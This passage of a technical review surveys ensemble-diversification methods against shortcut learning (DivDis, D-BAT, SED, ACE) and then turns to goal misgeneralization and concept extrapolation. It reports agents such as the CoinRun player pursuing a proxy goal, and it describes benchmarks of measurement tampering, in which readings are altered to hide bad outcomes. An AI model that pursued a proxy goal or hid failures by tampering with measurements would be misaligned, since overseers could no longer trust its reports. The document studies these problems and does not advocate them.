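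Their remedy is to adapt several copies of the normalization layers, average the copies' predictions and penalize similarity between their input gradients. (The paper's formula has a minus sign that would reward similarity, but the text makes clear that a penalty is intended.) They tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial damage such as noise, blur and fog. For a ResNet-50 on a stream of images with an uneven mix of classes, the gradient penalty raised average accuracy from 41.7% for plain copies to 43.3%. More than half of that gain came from fog, where plain copies scored 1.4% and penalized copies 15.8%, both well below the 33.6% the network scored without adaptation.

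Corrupted images are also a weak test of whether a model relies on shortcuts, because noise and fog weaken all features without making any particular one misleading. When a vision transformer adapted to one image at a time, a single adapted copy reached 60.6% accuracy, several copies without the gradient penalty reached 62.2%, and several with it reached 63.1%. A penalty that made the copies' predictions disagree on the unlabelled images reached 63.4%.

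## Predictors trained to disagree on unlabelled data

Two models can have orthogonal input gradients and still make the same prediction on every real image. Comparing their predictions directly avoids this problem. Both models must fit the labelled training data and therefore agree on it, so the comparison needs other images, which can be unlabelled. For the stacked pictures, these could be images that show a 0 with a truck or a 1 with a car. A model that uses the digit and a model that uses the vehicle make different predictions on such an image, while two models that use the digit make the same one.

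Two groups published methods of this kind at almost the same time. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which trains predictors to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled images. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT, which trains them to give opposite answers. This difference largely determines which unlabelled data each method can use.

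### DivDis: independent answers

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, or heads, that share all the earlier layers. Every head learns to classify the labelled data. On batches of unlabelled images, the loss also penalizes the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads:

L_MI = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that one head predicts a and the other predicts b, averaged over the batch, and p(a) and p(b) are each head's own average probabilities. The penalty is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. CMID uses a similar quantity, but on labelled training data and separately for each class.

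Lee and colleagues rejected the simpler idea of rewarding heads for giving different answers, because with two classes, one head can contradict another on every image while relying on the same feature.

Independence has a loophole of its own. A head that answers "truck" for every unlabelled image is independent of any other head. DivDis therefore adds a term for each head,

L_reg = Σ_a p(a) · log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

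where q is the mix of answers that the researcher expects, usually the mix of labels in the training data. The full loss is the classification loss of all heads plus λ₁ times the mutual information plus λ₂ times this term. On Waterbirds, the extra term raised worst-group accuracy from 77.5% to 82.4%. It made almost no difference on two CelebA tasks.

The heads train at the same time. In a test with points in a plane, they first learned nearly the same rule as ERM and diverged only once the classification loss had fallen. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, because the network processes an unlabelled batch as well as a labelled one. After training, a few labels from the shifted data are enough to choose a head.

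### D-BAT: opposite answers

Pagliardini and colleagues derive D-BAT from a worst-case argument. Suppose some unknown rule is right on both the training data and the shifted data. It must be one of the rules that fit the training data, so an ordinary model's error on the shifted data can't exceed its disagreement there with whichever of these rules contradicts it most often. D-BAT looks for that rule by training an ordinary model with ERM, freezing it, and then training a new model on the same labels with a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images.

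For two classes, the penalty on one image is

A = −log [ p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the ordinary model and the new one. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both models give "truck" a probability of 0.9, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the new model gives "truck" only 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20. With more than two classes, D-BAT treats one model's predicted class as one group and all the other classes as the other. The total loss is the classification loss plus α times the penalty.

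When Teney and colleagues trained one model at a time, the method failed because new models just switched to another pixel of the digit. Switching wouldn't help a new model disagree here, because another pixel of the same digit gives the same answer on the unlabelled pictures. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models together, but training was unstable and tended to produce more complex rules. Joint training also lost the simplest rule, which is sometimes the right one.

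D-BAT provably finds the second feature in an idealized case. Each example has a colour and a shape, both of which perfectly predict the label in training, and the ordinary model uses only colour. The unlabelled examples are those in which colour and shape indicate different labels. To contradict the ordinary model on all of them, the new model has to follow shape. If shape is the core feature, colour gives the wrong label on every unlabelled example, which is a much stronger condition than a distribution shift.

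The new model can also disagree without learning a different feature. If it can easily tell unlabelled images from training images, it can keep using the digit and reverse its answer on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues found that larger networks, which can do this more easily, needed a smaller α. They used values from 1 down to 0.000001.

### When the shortcut never fails in training

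In several benchmarks, Lee and colleagues deleted every training example that contradicted the shortcut, so that the shortcut correlated perfectly with the label. They used the original validation sets, which still contain such examples, as the unlabelled images. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Random guessing gives 50% on every task except MultiNLI, where it gives 33.3%.

| Label and shortcut | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DivDis |
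|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird, background | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| MultiNLI: contradiction, negation words | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |
| CelebA: open mouth, lipstick | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA: attractive, smiling | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA: heavy make-up, big lips | 23.0 | 49.3 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| CelebA: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9 | 34.0 | 83.7 | 67.1 |

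Just Train Twice and Group DRO had little chance here because they had no exceptions to reweight and no access to the shifted images. A fairer comparison on Waterbirds is to train two ordinary models and pick the better one with the same few labels that DivDis uses. This gave 36.0%, so the gain comes from training the heads to differ.

On the last CelebA task, DivDis did worse than ERM. ERM's 71.9% suggests that it was already using the hair to some extent. D-BAT always keeps an ordinary model to fall back on in such cases, but DivDis doesn't, because both of its heads change during training.

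DivDis also scored over 75% on the stacked pictures, where ERM, Group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than guessing. On the four-image collages, four heads averaged 73.5% (again taking the best head for each test), about the same as eight models trained with the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues (73.7%). When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, models trained with the gradient penalty learned only the digit, while DivDis still averaged 72.9%. They attribute this to DivDis comparing outputs, whose number doesn't grow with the image. But DivDis was also trained on unlabelled collages in which the blocks disagreed, which the 2021 gradient penalty didn't use. Even so, its best head reached only 53.4% on vehicles in the original collages, against an upper bound of 68.7%.

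Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled images drawn either from the test distribution or from a different one, such as digits stacked on frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the better of two models.

| Data | ERM | D-BAT, test-like unlabelled images | ERM | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour always matches | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
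| Digits with coats and dresses | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Stacked pictures | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |

(In the second setting, the coloured digits had only five classes, and the other five digits served as unlabelled images. Office-Home contains photographs and drawings of 65 kinds of everyday objects.)

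The gain on the stacked pictures fell from 23 points to 8 when the unlabelled pictures showed no cars or trucks. Researchers who can't collect images from the test distribution are more likely to be in this situation. On Office-Home, the gain was within the noise in both settings. The researchers also chose the better model by its accuracy on labelled validation images, and in the synthetic datasets the shortcut was random in those images.

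The Camelyon17 result is impressive but hard to attribute to disagreement. The best α there was 0.000001, so an unlabelled image could affect the network's output at most a millionth as strongly as a badly misclassified training image. With the usual loss, a training image's influence falls that low only at a margin of about 14. Passing images from the new hospital through a ResNet-50 could also help, because its normalization layers gather statistics from the images they process. Pagliardini and colleagues did not test this possibility. DivDis reached 90.4% on the same benchmark using unlabelled images from the validation hospital, ahead of NoisyStudent (86.7%), the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data.

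Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung contain a more natural shortcut. Many of these patients already have a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. With two heads and unlabelled X-rays, half of them with drains, DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737 in one of the paper's tables. Another table also lists 0.721 for DivDis, the same as for a simpler method that uses unlabelled data, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

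Lee and colleagues claim that DivDis can be tuned without labelled data from the shifted distribution. On the original Waterbirds and CelebA, the settings with the best accuracy on held-out training data also tended to have the best worst-group accuracy. Both datasets contain examples that break the shortcut. Without such examples, this tuning has the same weakness as tuning SIFER on images that share the shortcut.

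### Independent or opposite?

Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. If two models give opposite answers on every unlabelled image, their mutual information is maximal, so DivDis treats them as identical. Lee and colleagues had objected to training models to give opposite answers, because two such models may use the same feature. Both objections are correct, and which one matters depends on the unlabelled data.

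Take the pair of models that both methods should find on the stacked pictures, a perfect digit reader and a perfect vehicle recognizer. The table shows how different their answers are for different sets of unlabelled pictures. (The figures are calculated for two equally common classes and do not come from either paper.)

| Unlabelled pictures in which the digit matches the vehicle | Pictures on which the models disagree | Mutual information |
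|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.69 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 |

This pair gets the best possible score under D-BAT when the digit never matches the vehicle, and under DivDis when the digit matches half the time. In the last row, the unlabelled pictures look like the training pictures, and both methods give the two models the same score as two copies of one model.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved a version of this for points in a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The true label depends on the sign of x₁, and the shortcut uses the sign of x₂. Training points come only from the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the two rules agree. The ordinary model learns the shortcut, and the theorem describes which straight boundary each method finds next. For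 this comparison, Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis one model at a time, so that it differed from D-BAT only in its loss.

| Shortcut on the unlabelled points | D-BAT finds | Sequential DivDis finds |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | The true rule | A diagonal boundary between the shortcut and the true rule |
| Right half the time | The reverse of the shortcut | The true rule |

When the shortcut is wrong on every unlabelled point, those points lie in the top-right and bottom-left quarters. D-BAT favours the true rule here because it contradicts the shortcut on all of them. DivDis favours a rule that contradicts the shortcut on only half of them, as the diagonal does. When the unlabelled points cover the whole square evenly, the true rule contradicts the shortcut on half of them, so DivDis learns it, while D-BAT learns a rule that contradicts the shortcut everywhere.

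That last rule also misclassifies every training point, so D-BAT can reach it only if the penalty overrides the labels. Of all the straight boundaries that fit the training points, the true one disagrees with the shortcut most often, even when the shortcut is right half the time. A weak enough penalty might therefore avoid the failure. Pagliardini and colleagues had warned that too strong a penalty can force wrong answers when the unlabelled data resemble the training data.

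The theorem also helps explain why each group found its own loss better. When comparing the two losses, Pagliardini and colleagues drew unlabelled points only from the two quarters where the shortcut is wrong, while Lee and colleagues drew them from all four.

### How much the unlabelled data matter

Benoit and colleagues tested the prediction on the stacked pictures by varying how often the digit matched the vehicle in the unlabelled set. D-BAT did best when they never matched, and both forms of DivDis did best when they matched half the time. At other match rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 points, and it approached 50% for both methods as the match rate neared 100%. The same pattern appeared when they stacked digits on clothes. Neither changing the strength of the penalty nor training more models recovered the lost accuracy.

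These results are for the model in each set that did best on the test data (oracle selection), so they measure only whether training produced a good model. Someone who had to choose a model without the test data could at best match them.

A researcher who knew how often the shortcut was right on the unlabelled images could choose the method accordingly. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating this share and mixing the two losses to match, or collecting unlabelled data in which the shortcut is right a particular share of the time. But estimating the share normally requires knowing the shortcut or having some labels, and these methods were appealing partly because they didn't need that knowledge. Unlabelled images collected in the same way as the training set would mostly still follow the shortcut, which is the hardest case for both methods. ACE, a later method, requires disagreement on only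 some of the unlabelled data.

### Why diversity is not enough

A neural network can fit the training labels while giving almost any combination of answers on the unlabelled images. Most of these combinations don't match any useful feature, so a set of models can be very diverse without containing a good model.

Benoit and colleagues prove this with a counting argument. For n unlabelled images with two classes, there can be 2n − 1 models that pairwise agree on at most half of the images and are each right on at most half. Suppose there are two images and the correct answers are "truck, truck". Three models could answer "truck, car", "car, truck" and "car, car". Each pair agrees on at most one image, and each model is right on at most one. A fourth model with the correct answers would also meet the diversity requirement. In practice, researchers usually train only two models on thousands of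 images, which is too few to guarantee that one is right on more than half, so the method relies on the network's own tendency to learn sensible rules.

This makes the choice of network important. The researchers tried both methods with various architectures and pretraining methods on Office-Home and on Waterbirds with a complete correlation. The best choice beat the second-best by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet poorly predicted which network would do best. A vision transformer pretrained with masked images was the most accurate candidate on ImageNet but did much worse than the best choice in every case.

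Training more models did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's best model had 57.1% worst-group accuracy whether it trained two, three, four or five models. D-BAT leaves earlier models unchanged when it adds new ones, so the constant score means that no later model beat the better of the first two. DivDis scored between 48.4% and 51.7% with no trend, and it got worse with as many as 64 heads.

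The finding that two models are enough probably depends on the data. Waterbirds has one obvious shortcut and one core feature, so two models can cover both. On the collages, which have four equally predictive blocks, Lee and colleagues did better with four heads than with two (73.5% against 69.7%). If there are more shortcuts than models, the models may all fail to learn the core feature.

The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and kept only training images on which two shortcuts both gave the right label. One shortcut was easy for a simple fully connected network to learn, and the other suited a ResNet-18. They made one shortcut always wrong on the unlabelled images and the other right half the time. This table shows D-BAT's test accuracy in percent.

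| Shortcut that is always wrong on the unlabelled images | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one that suits the fully connected network | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| The one that suits ResNet-18 | 55.4 | 77.0 |

D-BAT starts from an ordinary model, so it worked only when the shortcut that model had learned was always wrong on the unlabelled images. Changing only the unlabelled data reversed the ranking of the two networks. The researchers ran this experiment only with D-BAT. They expect DivDis to show the same dependence, but its simultaneous training makes such a test hard to design.

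### Disagreeing on hard training images

For a dataset as broad as ImageNet, it isn't clear what a suitable set of shifted images would be. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, do without one. Their method, SED, applies the D-BAT penalty to the training images themselves and gives more weight to those that the ensemble finds hard. The weight of example n is

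w_n = ℓ_n / (mean of ℓ over the batch)²

where ℓ_n is the loss of the ensemble's averaged prediction. Early in training, the mean loss might be 5, and an example with a loss of 6 would have a weight of 0.24. Later, with a mean loss of 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 would have a weight of 8. The models therefore start to disagree only after they have learned to classify most images.

SED also reduces computation by comparing one random pair of models per batch instead of all pairs, and by training only the last two layers of a pretrained vision transformer. The table compares 50 models trained with SED and 50 trained independently with varied hyperparameters. It gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet's validation images, on ImageNet-A, and on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

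| Models | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary model | 85.4 | 37.9 | 44.7 |
| Best of 50 independent models | 85.5 | 38.5 | 45.6 |
| Best of 50 SED models | 82.6 | 39.0 | 45.8 |
| Average of 50 independent models | 85.5 | 42.5 | 48.5 |
| Average of 50 SED models | 83.6 | 50.6 | 53.8 |

Averaging the SED models' predictions gives a large gain on the two shifted sets but loses about 2 points on ordinary images. The best individual SED model is hardly better than the best independently trained model. The improvement therefore comes from the models making different mistakes that partly cancel, with little sign that any one model has found a better feature. In ensembles of five, SED also beat D-BAT and DivDis, even though both trained their models to disagree on unlabelled ImageNet-R images. Averaged D-BAT models scored 37.8% on ImageNet-A, about the same as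 a single ordinary model.

The researchers also used disagreement to detect images unlike the training data, and SED did this better than the other ensembles. However, the setting that best detected slightly corrupted photographs made all five models give different answers to essentially every image, and the ensemble classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly.

SED seems unsuited to data in which a spurious correlation has no exceptions. No stacked training picture shows a 0 with a truck, so a digit reader and a vehicle recognizer agree on all of them, however SED weights the pictures. The average weight in a batch is 1 divided by the mean loss, so it grows as the models fit the data better. The penalty would then mostly push models away from correct labels. Rubinstein and colleagues did not test this case, and they leave open when the method should work.

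### Disagreement at test time

Test-time adaptation has no labelled data at all. In the 2026 method of Shamsi and colleagues, which adapts several copies of a network's normalization layers, one version adds a penalty on agreement to the usual objective of confident predictions:

−(1 / (K(K − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} D_KL(p_i ‖ p_j)

Here K is the number of copies, p_i is copy i's prediction on the incoming images, and D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The term decreases as the copies' predictions move apart. The training labels limit how much a model can disagree in D-BAT, whereas the limits here come from the frozen layers and the requirement that predictions be confident, neither of which involves the correct answer.

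Another version keeps the copies' weights apart and pulls each copy back towards the original network. When the vision transformer adapted to one ImageNet-C image at a time, this version reached 62.9% accuracy, more than plain copies but less than copies trained to disagree in their predictions. Roughly two fifths of the gain from disagreement over plain copies came from images with zoom blur, where accuracy rose from 47.2% to 54.8%.

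For the ResNet-50 on a stream with an uneven mix of classes, training the copies to disagree raised accuracy to 42.3%, only about half a percentage point above plain copies and less than the gradient penalty achieved. On fog, where the gradient penalty had helped most, the copies trained to disagree scored only 1.9%.

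## Concept extrapolation and goal misgeneralization

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives wrong labels, but an agent (a program that chooses actions) can do more damage by skillfully pursuing the wrong task. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to a reward more likely. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

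The standard example of goal misgeneralization is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents ran past it and kept going right.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, restate the formal definition. Let R be the intended reward, R′ some other reward, and π the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Write π^R for a policy that maximizes R. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if

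- in training, π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R
- after the shift, π ≈ π^R′ but not π^R

In CoinRun, R equals 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and R′ equals 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end of the level. The two rewards agree on every training level, so the two goals have a complete spurious correlation.

### Wrong goal or lost skill?

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add to this definition the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task after the shift. They illustrate it with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at first. In training, a second player visits the spheres correctly, and the agent learns to follow it. If the agent's view is then turned upside down, it gets stuck in one place, which is a loss of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent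 is paired with a player that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully follows that player and collects repeated penalties, although it can observe them, and it scores lower than an agent that does nothing.

Their definition concerns only behaviour, so it does not require the agent to represent a goal internally. It also applies outside reinforcement learning. For example, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, whose values the model had to ask for. When an expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model still asked a question ("What's 6?") before giving the right answer.

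Goals can misgeneralize even when the training data is not completely ambiguous. In another of their games, an agent collects apples, which earn a reward, and shields, which earn nothing but protect it from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in 200-step episodes they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Their training had rewarded apples and not shields, so the data distinguished the two goals, but preferring shields had lost them little reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and behaved correctly. More varied training data is therefore a remedy when it is available.

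### Extending a goal beyond the training data

Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has proposed an approach for cases where nobody can. He explains it in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast. He calls the problem model splintering, which happens when the concepts used to define a goal stop fitting the world. In his toy example, pictures of smiling people are captioned "happy" and pictures of frowning people are captioned "sad". A reward defined on these pictures becomes ambiguous once a smiling face can appear with the word "sad".

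Concept extrapolation is the process of carrying the goal across such a break:

1. List the reward functions that are consistent with past experience.
2. Notice where they come apart in the new situation.
3. Extend the concept to the new situation, act cautiously so that all the candidates do reasonably well, or ask a person.

In the second step, the unlabelled data determine which distinctions matter, as the mismatched pictures did for DivDis and D-BAT. Armstrong's example is a picture of one 0 above another, labelled "zero", and a picture of one 1 above another, labelled "one". People see two features, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of features. If the unlabelled pictures show a 0 above a 1, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful candidates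 are different.

Armstrong also has a formalism for comparing an old model of the world with a new one. Each model consists of a set of features and a probability distribution over their values, and a translation maps the new features to the old ones. Applying this translation to the new distribution gives a distribution over the old features. If it matches the old model's distribution, the new model only adds detail. If it differs, the old model contained errors, and a distance between the two distributions can measure how large those errors were.

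Armstrong's example is a gas. The old features are pressure, volume and temperature, related by the ideal gas law, and the new ones describe atoms bouncing around. Depending on the atoms, the new model may reproduce the old law or deviate from it. The same comparison can be made in CoinRun, although this application is not Armstrong's. In the old model, "touched the coin" and "reached the right-hand end" are always both true or both false at the end of a successful level. In the new levels, there is a positive probability that one is true without the other, so the old and new distributions differ exactly where the two rewards do.

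The comparison detects the break but does not determine which reward to use. Armstrong is unsure whether the formalism is useful except as a thinking tool, because it is general enough to describe both successful and failed extrapolation.

### When can a concept be extended?

According to Armstrong, extrapolation is easy when the old concept approximated something simpler and more exact. This is often the case in physics, as when energy in Newton's theory gave way to energy in relativity. Other concepts can be extended in more than one way. "Temperature" now means both a physical quantity and a sensation, and these can disagree. Extrapolation fails when there are too many candidates and the consequences of a wrong choice are too serious. Armstrong regards human values as a collection of partly contradictory judgements, so no theory guarantees that they can be extended or that they can't.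 He considers it an experimental question how hard this is in practice.

Acting cautiously means combining the candidate goals with diminishing returns, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. An outcome that is terrible for one goal then gets a very low total, however good it is for the others. Filan objected that two candidates can be exact opposites, so that no compromise satisfies both. For example, past behaviour that fits always wanting a high bank balance also fits wanting a low one as soon as some irrelevant counter passes a new value. Armstrong accepts that caution does not work for strictly opposed goals. He would discount such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at them, much as people discount the hypothesis that emeralds will turn blue next year.

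That answer depends on a prior preference for some extrapolations over others. The preference may be reasonable, but it has to come from outside the data, and a preference for simplicity alone led the CoinRun agent to the right-hand wall. Armstrong says he does not want to rely much on simplicity and would add people's own views about how their values should change.

He also regards asking a person as a stopgap for systems less capable than people. He thinks most of the work is producing a list that includes a good candidate, and that choosing from the list is easier.

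### The 2023 CoinRun result

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea at his company, Aligned AI, with a method called ACE, for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". They first trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. Then they added ACE:

1. An agent moved through 50 levels with the coin in random places, mostly going right, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward or label, only images of the last two states and a grey bar that encoded its action.
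2. ACE compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
3. A person could look at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the right one, which supplies one bit of information.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with random coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

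A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates. The table shows how often each agent got the coin on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of moving right, jumping right and moving down-right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent, no human choice | 65.42% |
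| Agent with the chosen reward | 71.70% |

Many coins lie on the way to the right-hand end, so even the random agent collected more than half. Armstrong and colleagues describe the final result as a more than fourfold improvement because the best agent scored 16.2 points above the random agent, while the standard agent scored only 3.6 points above it. The best agent scored 12.6 points above the standard agent and still missed the coin in 28% of levels. With 50,000 levels, the random choice of levels adds only about 0.2 points of error, but the paper gives one figure per agent and doesn't report the spread across training runs.

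The ACE agents also had extra training on levels with random coins, which the standard agent lacked. Training an agent for the same 100,000 steps with the "go right" candidate would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. The recorded behaviour suggests that the reward did matter, because the ACE agent turned back for the coin in a level where the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever.

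A larger problem is that the 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary and does not explain how it turned the recordings into two reward functions. Readers can check the scores for consistency, but they can't rerun the step the claim depends on or find out how often it would produce a useless pair of candidates. The paper concludes that ACE "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation", but one game with two candidate goals, one of which a person could recognize immediately, is weak evidence for that.

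### ACE as a published loss

Two years later, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong et al., 2025) presented a loss function under the same name and noted that a patent was pending. The paper covers classification and does not revisit CoinRun, so it does not establish how the 2023 agent worked.

ACE uses the same kinds of labelled and unlabelled data as DivDis and D-BAT. The share of unlabelled examples on which the two competing features disagree is the mix rate, and ACE needs only a lower bound on it. Two output heads on a shared network train as follows:

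1. Both heads learn the labels of the training data in the ordinary way.
2. For each unlabelled image, multiply the heads' probabilities to find how likely it is that head 1 answers "truck" and head 2 "car", and the same for the reverse.
3. For each of these two kinds of disagreement, select the k images where it is most likely. If the lower bound is split evenly, k is half the bound times the number of images.
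4. Train the heads towards those opposite answers on the selected images only.

If g stands for a kind of disagreement, c₁ and c₂ for the answers it assigns to the heads, and S_g for the selected images, the added loss is

Σ_g (λ_g / k_g) Σ_{x in S_g} [−log p₁(c₁ | x) − log p₂(c₂ | x)]

Suppose the heads give "truck" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 on one image and 0.9 each on another. The chance of the answers "truck, car" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 on the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the second. ACE would select the first image, and its loss of 0.87 falls to zero as the heads become certain of their opposite answers. The second image adds nothing to the loss if it stays outside the top k, so the heads may go on agreeing there. In the experiments, each batch had 64 unlabelled examples, so a lower bound of 0.1 means selecting 3 examples for each kind of disagreement, and a bound of 0.5 means selecting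 16. The bound rises from zero during training so that the heads start with the clearest cases.

This is a form of self-training, in which a model's own predictions serve as labels. It amplifies small initial differences between the heads. Because the targets are definite answers, it also pushes decision boundaries away from dense clusters of data. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie in the sparse regions between clusters, and that the boundary of a blend of two concepts would cut through a cluster.

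Daniels and colleagues prove that a perfect pair of heads has zero loss as long as the bound for each kind of disagreement does not exceed its true rate. The DivDis loss (Lee and colleagues) and the D-BAT loss (Pagliardini and colleagues) each have this property at only one mix rate. Daniels and colleagues' guarantee is modest, because ordinary training also gives the perfect pair the lowest loss, as they point out, but rarely finds it.

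### Tests at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets in which the shortcut never fails in training: points in a plane, the stacked pictures, digits with clothes, and complete-correlation versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1 and ran each setting three times. They scored the methods by accuracy on both features, after using test labels to match each head to the feature it had learned.

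ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1, and ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above. The version with the 0.1 bound lost accuracy as the mix rate rose, presumably because it left most of the informative images unused. The version with the 0.5 bound did poorly when disagreements were rarer than that bound implies. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the theory and the experiments of Benoit and colleagues would suggest.

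The comparison probably understates D-BAT's performance. Daniels and colleagues tuned the strength of its penalty by the combined loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled data, which they call an unprincipled criterion for this method. Most of the values they chose were between 0.1 and 0.3, but they note that D-BAT's inventors found values between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective.

ACE's results depended heavily on whether it used separate bounds for the two kinds of disagreement or one joint bound. Separate bounds worked better on the balanced datasets and a joint bound on the others. For example, in CelebA at a mix rate of 0.5, one kind of disagreement makes up 49% of the unlabelled images and the other 1%. Splitting a bound of 0.1 evenly would require 5% of each, which violates the condition of the proof. Someone without labels would have to guess which case applies.

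They also tested the original Waterbirds, where a few training images show birds on mismatched backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations for the worst group.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
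| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE with the higher bound is clearly the best at learning the background as a separate feature, which it was designed to do. Its worst-group accuracy of 70.9% is within noise of DivDis's. Puli and colleagues reached about the same accuracy on Waterbirds with well-tuned ERM, so much of ACE's 20-point gain over ERM in this table comes from a weak baseline.

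The ACE loss on held-out data, including unlabelled images, correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy, so one can use it to choose settings without any labels from after the shift. It can also help set the bound. In principle the loss stays flat while the bound is below the true mix rate and rises once the bound is above it, so one can try many bounds and keep the highest that doesn't raise the loss. This worked very well on the synthetic images and moderately well on Waterbirds and CelebA. But Daniels and colleagues chose the cut-off for what counts as a rise after seeing the true mix rates and test results, and they describe it as ad hoc.

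They also note that, whatever the bound, the heads can satisfy the loss by disagreeing over something irrelevant, as long as both still fit the labelled data. All the experiments used just two heads. With F heads giving yes-or-no answers, there are 2^F − 2 ways to disagree. That is 2 ways for two heads and 14 for the four heads that the four-image collages would need, so each kind of disagreement would get far fewer images per batch.

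### Detecting tampered measurements

Measurement tampering is the closest the 2025 paper comes to studying an agent's goal. A model learns to use several measurements, such as sensor readings, to predict whether an outcome was good. In the trusted data, the measurements are always accurate, so they look good exactly when the outcome was good. In the untrusted data, someone may have altered them to hide a bad outcome, and the task is to tell real successes from fake ones.

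Here ACE used only one kind of disagreement, because tampering never makes a good outcome look bad. For the same reason, the head to keep is the one that answers "no" where the two differ. Daniels and colleagues tested two language models, CodeGen-350M and Pythia-1B, on one dataset each, with eight runs per method. ACE beat DivDis and two simple baselines, but the best method was a probe, a small classifier on the model's internal activations, trained to detect measurements that contradict one another. The probe had an AUC of 0.985 on the first dataset and 0.961 on the second. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the first dataset and was further behind on the second.

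ACE did not use the measurements from the untrusted data, so it could still work where tampering leaves no contradictions. But the bound was 0.1 and about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake successes, so the test did not cover a badly wrong bound.

### What ambiguity rules out

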